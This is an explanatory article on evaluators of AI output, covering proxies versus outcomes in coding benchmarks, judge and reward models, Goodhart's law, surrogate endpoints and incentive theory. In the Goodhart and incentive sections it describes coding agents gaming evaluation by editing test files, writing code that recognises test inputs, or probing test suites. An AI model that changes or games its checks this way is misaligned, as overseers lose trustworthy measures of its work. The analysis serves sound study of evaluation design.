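# Evaluators for AI task outputs: measuring the right properties, proxies and outcomes, and who holds authority

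## What an evaluator is, and the difference between a proxy and an outcome

An evaluator is anything that assigns a verdict or a score to a piece of work, such as a teacher marking an essay or a program that checks whether a calculation is right. In artificial intelligence, evaluators mostly judge the output of language models, such as answers, reports and computer code. Developers use them to decide which model is better, which of several drafts to show a user, and which behaviour to reinforce in training. Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so developers have handed much of this work to automatic tests and other models. It matters whether an evaluator's scores track what the user wants, and who decides what it rewards and how its verdicts are used.

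Suppose an AI coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) reads a bug report, changes the code and submits the change, called a patch, for a software project's maintainers to merge into the shared code. The agent is the worker, as a human programmer who submitted the same patch would be. The project wants a correct patch that later programmers can build on, and this is the target property. Nobody can observe it directly when the patch arrives, so an evaluator judging the patch relies on a proxy measure, something easier to observe that stands in for the target property, such as whether the project's tests pass. The ground-truth outcome is what happens once the patch is in use, such as whether the bug stays fixed or users report it again three months later. Checking the evaluator also requires reference labels, which are verdicts to compare with the evaluator's own.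 The rate at which the two match is the evaluator's agreement. Reference labels usually come from people, and researchers treat them as correct for the comparison, though they can be wrong.

### How far each measure stands from the outcome

The patch looks tidy, with sensible names, clean formatting and a clear description. Tidiness is the easiest property to observe, but a tidy patch can still leave the bug in place.

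Running tests gets closer to measuring the outcome. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, does this. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model receives the issue description and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch. Two sets of tests then run on the patched code. Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-Pass tests already passed on the old code and should still pass, so they catch patches that break something else.

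A maintainer's decision to merge is even closer to the outcome than passing tests, because maintainers also check for things the tests don't cover. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, though they also accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had actually merged.

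The measure closest to the outcome is whether the patch works a year later without costly repairs. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) frames the practical question for a project as what it costs to keep the code. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed the lines that people and coding agents added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded whether a later change altered or deleted each one. Overall, agent and human lines were changed at about the same rate. The hazard ratio, which compares the two rates, was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45. But a line can change because the project is growing, rather than because its author made a mistake. When Xia and Miller counted only corrective changes, such as bug fixes, agent lines received them at a 49% higher rate than human lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had touched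 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

Even this measure depends on how researchers construct it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 analyses on one set of 854,139 merged lines, varying defensible choices made in earlier studies. For agents working under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, agent code lasted longer than human code in almost every analysis, though the size of the difference varied. For Devin, an agent that works autonomously, the result depended on the choices. Its code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories when every line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 when the analysis allowed for the fact that lines in the same repository tend to change together. Rahman and colleagues also re-ran Xia and Miller's design on their own data and found that the result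 on corrective changes depended on how those changes were identified, so the 49% figure deserves some caution.

A more direct way to measure maintainability is to give the code to another programmer and time how long they take to change it. This fits the ISO 25010 standard, which defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a system. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 151 participants, most of them professionals. One group added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. New participants then extended a randomly assigned solution without AI. Neither their speed nor the quality of their code differed significantly between the solutions written with AI and those written without it. Random assignment makes this cleaner evidence than repository histories, but the experiment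 took place in late 2024, before autonomous coding agents were common, and a one-afternoon task is itself a proxy for years of maintenance.

### The main kinds of evaluator

An automatic test runs the output and compares the result with an expected one. It covers only the cases its author thought of, and it misses anything that does not show in behaviour, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code. Running a test takes little effort, but writing a good one takes a programmer's time. A formal proof checker takes a claim and a proof written in a formal language such as Lean and verifies each inference mechanically. If the proof passes, the claim holds for every input, which no finite set of tests can establish. The checker cannot detect a claim that fails to capture what the user meant. If the claim about a sorting program requires only that the resulting list be in order,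 a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Most of the effort goes into writing the specification and the proof.

Human experts can draw on much more information. A maintainer can read the patch, run it, remember why the project abandoned the same idea two years ago, and ask the author a question. But experts cannot observe future failures, they disagree with one another, and they struggle to follow every step of a long agent run. Their reviews also take time. Xia and Miller argue that agents have upset the old balance between writing code and reviewing it, because only reviewing still happens at human speed. This is their interpretation, and they did not measure the imbalance directly.

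A judge model is a language model prompted to score outputs, an approach called "LLM-as-a-judge". Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, distinguishes judges that score one output at a time, judges that compare two, and judges that work through a checklist. A basic judge model has only the text in its prompt, so it can assess an explanation of the patch but cannot find out what the patch does when it runs. Developers can also give it tools and the record of the worker's steps. Yu reviews an experiment on 55 AI development tasks in which a judge with this access disagreed with the majority of human experts 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a judge that received only the final output. The models are now old, but access to the evidence plausibly accounts for much of the gap. A basic judgement takes one model call, whereas one with tools could take tens of minutes per task. Longer records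 don't necessarily help, since *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found them more expensive to process and harder to judge.

Rubric graders split the standard into separate criteria, for instance "the patch handles an empty file", and a judge model marks each as met or not. This makes the verdict easier to inspect, but a defect outside the rubric doesn't lower the worker's score, and someone who knows the task has to write the criteria. Marking the criteria also takes judgment. In *Rubricon* (2026) a small model, GPT-5 mini, repeated its own verdicts on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, but a grader can be consistently wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even when leading models checked detailed criteria for coding and research tasks. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) graders did worse on expert tasks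 than on general ones, with average scores of 0.768 and 0.811 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of met from unmet criteria.

Reward models come out of training on human or automated preferences. The training data consist of pairs of outputs in which somebody, or some program, has marked the better one, and the model learns to give each output a single number, r. In the standard formulation that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use, the scores of outputs A and B translate into a predicted preference:

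P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between a reward model's scores matters. If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. There is no reason to expect the score to reflect a quality that never influenced the original preferences. The score also comes without an explanation, although newer "generative" reward models write out a rationale before deciding. Collecting preferences and training the model is expensive, but each score afterward takes little compute, so developers use reward models when they need very many scores.

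### Comparing systems, choosing an output, training a worker

People often speak of an evaluator as accurate or inaccurate in general. In practice it depends on what they do with the score.

When someone compares two coding agents by averaging scores over many tasks, random errors tend to cancel, but a systematic bias towards one agent's style does not. In a small example from *Autorubric* (2026), two judge models ranked three research systems in the same order overall, but agreed on the full order for only 15 of 65 individual questions (23%). Two random orderings would match about one time in six.

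Choosing one output is harder, because there is no averaging to rescue a bad verdict. Imagine that the agent writes four patches for the same bug and the project merges the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-n selection. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested it on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across the whole collection, which many teams would accept. Landesberg then computed how much of the possible gain the judge delivered:

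recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

Recovery was 21%. Most of the variation in scores, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference labels, lay between prompts, because some prompts generally drew better answers than others. The judge tracked those differences well but was much less useful for choosing among answers to the same prompt, where the correlation fell to 0.27. It also gave identical scores in about two thirds of comparisons, which made choosing harder. In Landesberg's worked example, four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties them all, the expected quality of the pick is about 0.74, however well the judge separates easy prompts from hard ones. In a separate test with two candidates, asking the judge to compare the answers directly raised recovery from 21% to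 61%, though the gain did not carry over fully to four candidates.

Optimisation pressure means training a worker, or selecting or revising its outputs, so that the evaluator scores them higher. Selection is a mild form, and training applies far more pressure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the worker's answers and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the worker to make high-scoring answers more likely. Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, the benchmark score closely predicted performance at best-of-16 selection, with a correlation of 0.87. When they trained a worker against 17 of the models, the benchmark separated the poor ones from the rest but was little help in choosing among the decent ones. High-scoring reward models built on a different base model from the worker's often failed to improve it.

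Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *R-Align*. They trained the same worker against each of two generative reward models whose accuracy on three benchmarks differed by less than a percentage point. The reward climbed steadily in both runs, but on separate tests of ability one worker kept improving and the other collapsed. They attribute this to the reasons behind the reward models' verdicts. On one benchmark, 59% of the harmful reward model's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, such as a preference for bullet points, against 40% for the other. This explanation is less certain than the divergence itself, because there was only one pair of runs and one model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and graded against them. Benchmark accuracy, the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the reference, can also be a poor guide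 for more general reasons. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that the pairs in a benchmark may look quite unlike the outputs that the worker produces during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that accuracy counts every misranking equally, although some do no harm to training and a few even help.

### Authority and succession

A good measurement does not settle who may rely on it. Authority over a worker's output consists of four powers:

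- to set the standard, that is, to decide what counts as a good patch (whoever has this right is the standard owner);
- to give the verdict on a particular patch;
- to act on the verdict, by merging the patch, rejecting it or sending it back;
- to change the evaluator, by editing the tests, rewriting the judge's prompt or installing a different model.

One maintainer of a small project may hold all four. In a larger project, a steering group writes the contribution rules, an automatic test suite passes or fails the patch, a maintainer merges it, and an infrastructure team looks after the tests. An agent with permission to edit the test files can change its own evaluator, even if nobody intended that. People can also act without a verdict. Xia and Miller found that each additional 10 percentage points of patches merged without review was associated with roughly 6% more upkeep for agent code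 relative to human code. This association is across 177 projects, and those that skip review more often may differ in other ways.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a team that used judge models in an educational AI product and handled these powers with some care. The staff wrote down which decision each evaluator was meant to support, which tied its verdict to an action. They capped panels at five runs of the judge to limit cost and delay. Before making a rubric more lenient, they checked that its parts remained consistent, and they kept a set of severe cases for testing the new wording.

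Succession occurs when one evaluator replaces another and gains its authority. This happens when a judge model takes over from human reviewers and, less visibly, when a supplier updates the judge model. In *ARE-bench* (2026), two judge models agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 verdicts, yet one passed 648 of the 1,764 items that the other failed. A team can detect such shifts by keeping an anchor set of fixed items and human labels, and rescoring the items whenever the evaluator changes.

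### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish when a proxy must fail and when it can safely replace the target property, but someone still has to check whether a real project meets those conditions. Agreement studies measure how often verdicts match reference labels on existing outputs, so they reveal little about outputs that a worker has learned to shape to the evaluator. Optimisation experiments study those outputs by using one evaluator to train the worker or select its outputs, while tracking quality with a separate measure. Comparisons with experts and later outcomes are closest to measuring what users care about, but they take time, and without random assignment a difference may reflect the tasks that agents received. Replacement experiments run the old and new evaluators on the same outputs to show which verdicts change, but researchers need outside evidence to learn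 which evaluator is right. Laws, contracts and project rules show who formally holds authority, and field experiments that vary who decides can show how people use it.

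## Theory: when a proxy can stand in for the property that matters

Psychologists measure anxiety with questionnaires, doctors test drugs by their effect on blood pressure, and employers pay bonuses on sales figures. Each of these fields has its own account of when such a proxy can replace the thing it stands for. Most of that reasoning applies to evaluators of AI output, but some of it assumes things about people that may not be true of a trained model.

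### Validity and reliability

A psychologist cannot observe anxiety directly, so she writes a questionnaire and then has to show that the answers reflect anxiety rather than, say, a habit of agreeing with whatever the form suggests. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the term "construct validity" for the extent to which a test's scores reflect an unobservable quality, or construct, such as anxiety. The target property of a new software patch, such as its maintainability, is also a construct because a project cannot observe it directly.

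Reliability only requires consistency. Suppose a judge model gives every patch 7 out of 10, even when a team reruns it, rewords the prompt or reformats the code. The judge is perfectly reliable, but a patch that deletes the user's files also gets a 7, so the score has no validity as a measure of quality.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this contrast into two measurements. Someone edits an output, and the judge gives a verdict on both versions:

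invariance = P(verdict stays the same, given an edit that leaves the target property alone)

sensitivity = P(verdict changes, given an edit that alters the target property)

The judge that always gives a 7 has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Averaging the two measures would give both of these useless judges 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that any combination of the two values is possible, so a judge with high invariance can have any sensitivity. They tested seven judge models on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With cut-offs set so that invariance was at least 0.90, the judges had an invariance of 0.945 and a sensitivity of 0.319. Sensitivity counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction, so even a high value would not be enough to establish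 validity.

Some reliability statistics measure very little about the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists and calculated KR-20, a standard coefficient for how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. The coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A team that took 0.52 as a sign of a mediocre judge would be mistaken, because a perfect judge would also have scored 0.52. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

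Validity also requires that scores for different qualities differ when the qualities do, which psychologists call discriminant validity. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judge models rate answers separately on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The correlation exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Some correlation is natural because good answers tend to be good in several ways, but figures this high suggest that the five scores mostly reflected one general impression. The models are old now, and newer ones may separate the criteria better.

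According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), researchers have mostly checked whether judge models' verdicts look plausible (face validity) and match another measure (convergent validity), and have paid little attention to construct validity. Plausibility is an especially weak check because language models write coherent justifications even for wrong verdicts.

The same fluency makes it risky to reuse a proxy that worked for human workers. A programmer who explains clearly why a bug occurred has usually understood it, so a reviewer can reasonably treat a good explanation as a sign of a good patch, but a language model can write an equally clear explanation for a patch that doesn't work. Construct validity means the same thing for AI workers, but a team has to gather new evidence that the proxy tracks the property.

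### From a score to a decision

A score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, therefore proposed validating a particular interpretation or use of a score. The person who wants to use the score first writes out every inference from the observed performance to the decision, then looks for evidence for each.

A team that has tried a coding agent on 50 bugs and wants to merge its patches without human review has to make four inferences. Scoring goes from the patches to their scores, and it fails if the tests accept broken code. Generalisation goes from these 50 bugs to the others the team might have chosen, which requires a large and representative enough sample. Extrapolation goes from passing tests to working well in use, which requires evidence from outside the test suite. The decision inference goes from an estimate of quality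 to a rule, such as merging automatically once the pass rate exceeds 95%. Strong evidence for one inference doesn't support the others. For example, running the tests on 5,000 bugs instead of 50 would improve generalisation, but it wouldn't show whether patches that pass the tests work well in use.

People easily overlook the decision inference. A school might use a readiness test to decide which children should wait a year before starting. To justify this policy, the school needs evidence that waiting helps low scorers. Showing that they do badly at school isn't enough, because they might do just as badly a year later. Similarly, a judge model may correctly identify weak patches, but sending them back to the agent may not improve them.

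Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to including such questions under validity. In his view, the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose. The distinction is useful for evaluators because different people may need to address each concern. Whoever built the judge can show what its scores track, but the project has to decide how many bad merges it will tolerate to save reviewers' time. The project still needs both answers before it stops reviewing patches, whether or not it calls both of them validity.

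The argument also goes out of date faster with AI workers, because a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight, while a human programmer's habits change slowly. After a replacement, the team's sample of 50 bugs describes the previous model's work.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Clinical researchers usually want to know whether a treatment prevents death or serious illness, but finding out can take years and thousands of patients. They often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, and call it a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that correlation with the true endpoint is not enough to justify this substitution. He reserved the word "surrogate" for a measure on which a test for a difference between treatments is also a valid test for a difference on the true endpoint.

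He turned the definition into two conditions. Let x be the treatment, S(t) the history of the surrogate up to time t, and λ the rate at which patients die at time t:

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

λ(t; S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

The first condition is that once the researcher knows how the surrogate has developed, also knowing which treatment the patient received does not help predict death. The treatment therefore cannot affect survival except through the surrogate. The second condition is that the surrogate helps predict death. An ordinary correlation between the surrogate and death is evidence only for the second condition.

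The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how much the first condition matters. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to prescribe drugs that suppress those beats. The investigators tried the drugs on 2,309 such patients, and the drugs suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 of them. They then randomly assigned those 1,727 to continue with a drug or take a placebo, so the proxy had improved in every patient before the comparison began. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped giving both drugs. The final count, as summarised by Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

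Irregular heartbeats did predict death. If the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing these heartbeats, deaths should have fallen. The drugs must also have harmed patients in some other way, and the investigators could not say how.

The same thing can happen with code. In an invented example, the current version of an agent passes the tests on 60 bugs out of 100, and 90% of its passing patches hold up in use, for 54 lasting fixes. A new version passes on 70 bugs, but only 70% of its passing patches hold up, for 49 lasting fixes. Passing the tests is a good sign for either version, yet the pass rate rises by ten points while the number of lasting fixes falls by five. METR's comparison of AI and human patches is tentative evidence of a similar gap, though the human patches had already passed one review, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

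Prentice held that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might serve for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to serve for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. For an AI worker, the "treatment" is whatever distinguishes one version from another, so every new training run is in effect a new treatment, whereas drug companies sell the same molecule for years. A test suite could be a fair surrogate for comparing two agents that never trained on it but a poor one for comparing either of them with an agent that did, because training on the tests can let an agent pass without writing good code.

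Choosing the cutoff for a proxy is also difficult. Prentice considers using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from the disease in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without the diagnosis face very little risk, but narrow enough that, among women with the diagnosis, those who were screened and those who were not are equally likely to die. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. A project that grades patches as pass or fail has the same difficulty, because patches with the same grade should carry the same risk whichever agent wrote them.

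*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Molenberghs (2002) notes that the two conditions match Prentice's own definition only when the endpoints are binary. Researchers often use a looser version, such as the one in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, which requires that the treatment's effect on the outcome stop being statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. A small study can meet that requirement just because it has too little data to detect the remaining effect.

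Later methods measure how good a surrogate is instead of passing or failing it. In *Informed decision‐making*, Weir and Taylor (2022) distinguish patient-level evidence, that people with better surrogate values have better outcomes, from trial-level evidence, that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. British guidance they quote warns against relying on the patient level alone. Most studies of judge models provide only the equivalent of patient-level evidence, since they check verdicts on individual outputs. A developer deciding whether to ship a new version needs the equivalent of trial-level evidence, which comes from comparing many past versions to see whether higher scores came with better results in use. With enough versions, the developer could also estimate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain on the proxy that supports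 predicting any gain in the outcome.

### Goodhart's law in four forms

Selecting or training for a high score can itself make a proxy worse. This was not the problem in CAST, where doctors were not competing for low arrhythmia counts. The effect is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

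- Regressional: the score is quality plus some random error, so choosing the highest score also favours lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks quality over the ordinary range, but selection pushes into a range where it no longer does. A wind gauge can be accurate in normal weather and read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits.
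- Causal: someone acts on the proxy, or on something that goes along with quality without producing it. In the example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length, and rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: another party with different goals exploits the metric. According to a possibly apocryphal story, the colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras.

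The regressional, extremal and causal forms don't require bad intent, so they apply to a model's outputs as readily as to a programmer's. Whether the adversarial form applies is less clear, because Manheim and Garrabrant define it by an agent's goals, and people disagree about whether language models have goals in the relevant sense. This disagreement may matter little to the evaluator. If an agent can edit the test files, and training rewards it whenever the tests pass, training can reinforce the editing whether or not the model has goals in that sense. The 2022 scaling paper left out adversarial effects because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their evaluator, and it warned that its results might not hold for more capable models.

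### The best of n drafts

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Put the score and the true quality of each draft on a standard scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. A draft with score z then has an expected quality of r × z. When a project picks the highest-scoring of n drafts, the choice depends on the scores alone, so

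expected quality of the pick = r × expected maximum of n standard normal values

The expected maximum is 1.03 for four drafts and 1.77 for sixteen. With r = 0.5, the pick has an expected quality of 0.51 out of four drafts and 0.88 out of sixteen, compared with 0 for a random draft. Half of the apparent gain is luck. An evaluator with r = 0.5 needs just over 30 drafts to do as well as a perfect evaluator does with four.

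In this model, the evaluator delivers a fraction r of the possible gain, provided that r is the correlation among drafts for the same task. The model predicts that Landesberg's judge recovers 27% of the possible gain. The measured figure is 21%, and the judge's frequent ties probably explain part of the difference.

Anyone who knows r can multiply the top score by it to get an unbiased estimate of quality. *Embedded Agency* treats this kind of Bayesian correction as the reason regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to beat. The correction makes the project's expectations more realistic, but if r is the same for every draft, the same draft still ranks first.

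The results change if the correlation breaks down among extreme scores. Suppose the earlier assumptions hold up to a score of 2, which about one draft in 44 exceeds. Above 2, the high score comes from something other than quality, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. In a mild version, drafts above 2 are no better than average, with a mean quality of 0, and in a harsher version their mean quality is −1.

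| Drafts | Expected top score | Quality if r = 0.5 throughout | Quality if drafts above 2 average 0 | Quality if drafts above 2 average −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.21 | −0.56 |

The expected score rises with every extra draft in all three cases. In the mild version, quality improves between four and sixteen drafts and then falls. In the harsh version, quality is worse with sixteen drafts than with four, and with 64 it is worse than if the project chose at random. The chance that the chosen draft comes from the broken range is 9% with four drafts, 31% with sixteen and 77% with 64. Correcting by r no longer helps, because r describes drafts that are now rarely chosen.

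A proxy can stop tracking its goal without crossing a sharp threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. If the errors follow a power law with thicker tails than the goal, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring items.

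So an evaluator's accuracy matters most on outputs that score unusually high, and ordinary validation gives little information about that. In the example above, a random sample of 500 drafts would contain only about eleven with scores over 2. The overall correlation could look acceptable even if all eleven were bad.

The calculation applies to human drafts too, but people rarely write 64 versions of a patch, while an agent can easily do so. Training raises the risk further because it can turn a type of output that began as one in 44 into the usual one. Researchers have measured how far quality falls in such cases, but no one can work out from theory alone when the decline begins.

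### Rewarding only what can be measured

So far the worker's output has had one score and one quality. Most work has several qualities, and a project can measure some much better than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the test.

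In the model, a teacher divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The school gains a benefit B(t₁, t₂), and the effort costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂). The school observes t₁ plus a random error with variance σ², and pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured performance. The teacher then chooses the effort that suits the teacher best. Writing ρ for the teacher's aversion to risk, and subscripts for derivatives, the best rate of incentive pay is

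α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The numerator is therefore the value of extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator reduces the incentive further when measurement is noisy and the teacher dislikes uncertain pay.

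Suppose measurement is perfect, so the denominator is 1, and B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If neither task affects the other, the best rate is 10. If each extra unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of other teaching, the best rate falls to 6, and if it displaces a whole unit, the best rate falls to 2. If each extra unit of test preparation instead brings half a unit of other teaching with it, the best rate rises to 14.

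The right incentive can even be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, when a job done without any care is worthless. The builder has no preference about how to split effort between the two. Any bonus for speed then leads the builder to put all effort into speed, so a fixed wage is best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This assumes the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for the fixed wage and divide it as the homeowner asks.

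A trained model receives no wage, and there is no obvious reason to think it dislikes risk, but these differences weaken the argument less than one might expect. Risk aversion appears only in the denominator, while the case for weaker incentives comes from the displaced work in the numerator. Holmstrom and Milgrom also say that risk aversion is not essential. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a related result for AI without any wage contract, which *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) summarises. If an AI's goal omits some of what people care about, pursuing that goal to the optimum can be catastrophic for them.

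We don't yet know whether measured and unmeasured qualities compete for a model's effort as they do for a teacher's time. They plausibly compete when an agent has a fixed amount of computation for each patch and must divide it between passing the tests and tidying the code. But training on tested problems may also improve the agent's untested work, in which case the formula implies that the reward should be stronger. To find out which case applies, developers have to track qualities they don't reward.

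The builder's willingness to take care without a bonus also has only a rough counterpart in AI models. A model's unrewarded good habits come from its earlier training, and further training can erode them permanently. Removing the reward doesn't automatically restore them, whereas a teacher who enjoys encouraging curiosity may return to it when the school abolishes the bonus. Developers therefore have reason to be more cautious than the original theory recommends, and can do so by stopping training early or by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point.

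Workers can also spend effort manipulating the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her pupils. They note that an employer facing such manipulation should weigh the wasted effort against the real work that the incentive produces. Manipulation is risky and laborious for a teacher, but it may be easy for an agent that can try thousands of variations against a test suite, which is another reason to weaken the reward.

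Besides weakening the reward, an employer in the model can restrict what the worker may do, or split the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a fixed wage. A project that uses AI agents can likewise take away an agent's permission to edit the tests, or leave the unmeasured work to a person or an AI model not trained on the test score.

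## Agreement with human labels, and tests that edit the output

A team that wants to use a judge model usually starts by measuring how often it agrees with human labels. This percentage is easy to obtain, but it may show little about which features of an output affect the judge's verdict.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose a maintainer and a judge model each accept or reject the same 100 patches.

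| | Maintainer accepts | Maintainer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 85 patches, which sounds good until one notices that a judge accepting every patch unread would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that would arise if the two had given out their labels independently, at the same overall rates:

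κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

By chance, the maintainer and the judge would both accept 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of patches and both reject 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, so pₑ is 0.71 and κ is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so the judge that accepts everything gets 0. If the maintainer and the judge had each accepted half of the patches, the same 85% agreement would have given a κ of 0.70.

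Kappa doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. In the table, the judge accepted half of the patches that the maintainer rejected, but rejected only 5 of the 80 that the maintainer accepted. For a project where bad merges do more harm than wasted reviews, the first figure matters more than kappa. Kappa also treats the two raters symmetrically, so it can't show which was right when they disagreed.

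### MT-Bench and the human ceiling

The comparison that did most to establish judge models is in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers in pairs. On the first part of the questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

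With ties included, those figures drop to 66% and 63%. Random judges would agree on half of the verdicts without ties and a third with ties, so the chance-corrected agreement between GPT-4 and a human is about 0.70 without ties and just under 0.5 with them. The gap is large because Zheng and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after they swapped the two answers. The 85% therefore covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons, and the excluded ones include many on which GPT-4 was inconsistent. Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. These models are now obsolete, but choosing easier pairs can still raise a judge's measured agreement.

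People disagree with one another, so their own agreement is a natural ceiling for a judge's agreement with them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges with this ceiling on two datasets. On PandaLM, a collection of general instructions, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753 against a human ceiling of 0.920, so it was clearly worse than a person. On Judge's Verdict, which contains graded answers to technical questions, the best judge had 0.620 and people had 0.562. When individual labels are this noisy, a judge can match the typical human view more often than one human matches another without being right more often, so the higher kappa doesn't make the judge better than people at assessing answers.

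### How much of the labels surface form explains

A judge's agreement with human labels is good evidence only if the judge has to assess quality to achieve it. Chen and colleagues checked this by fitting simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. Given two answers, these predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%. On three sets of pairs that developers use to test reward models, they matched 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench, 62.4% in RewardBench 2 and 54.7% in RM-Bench.

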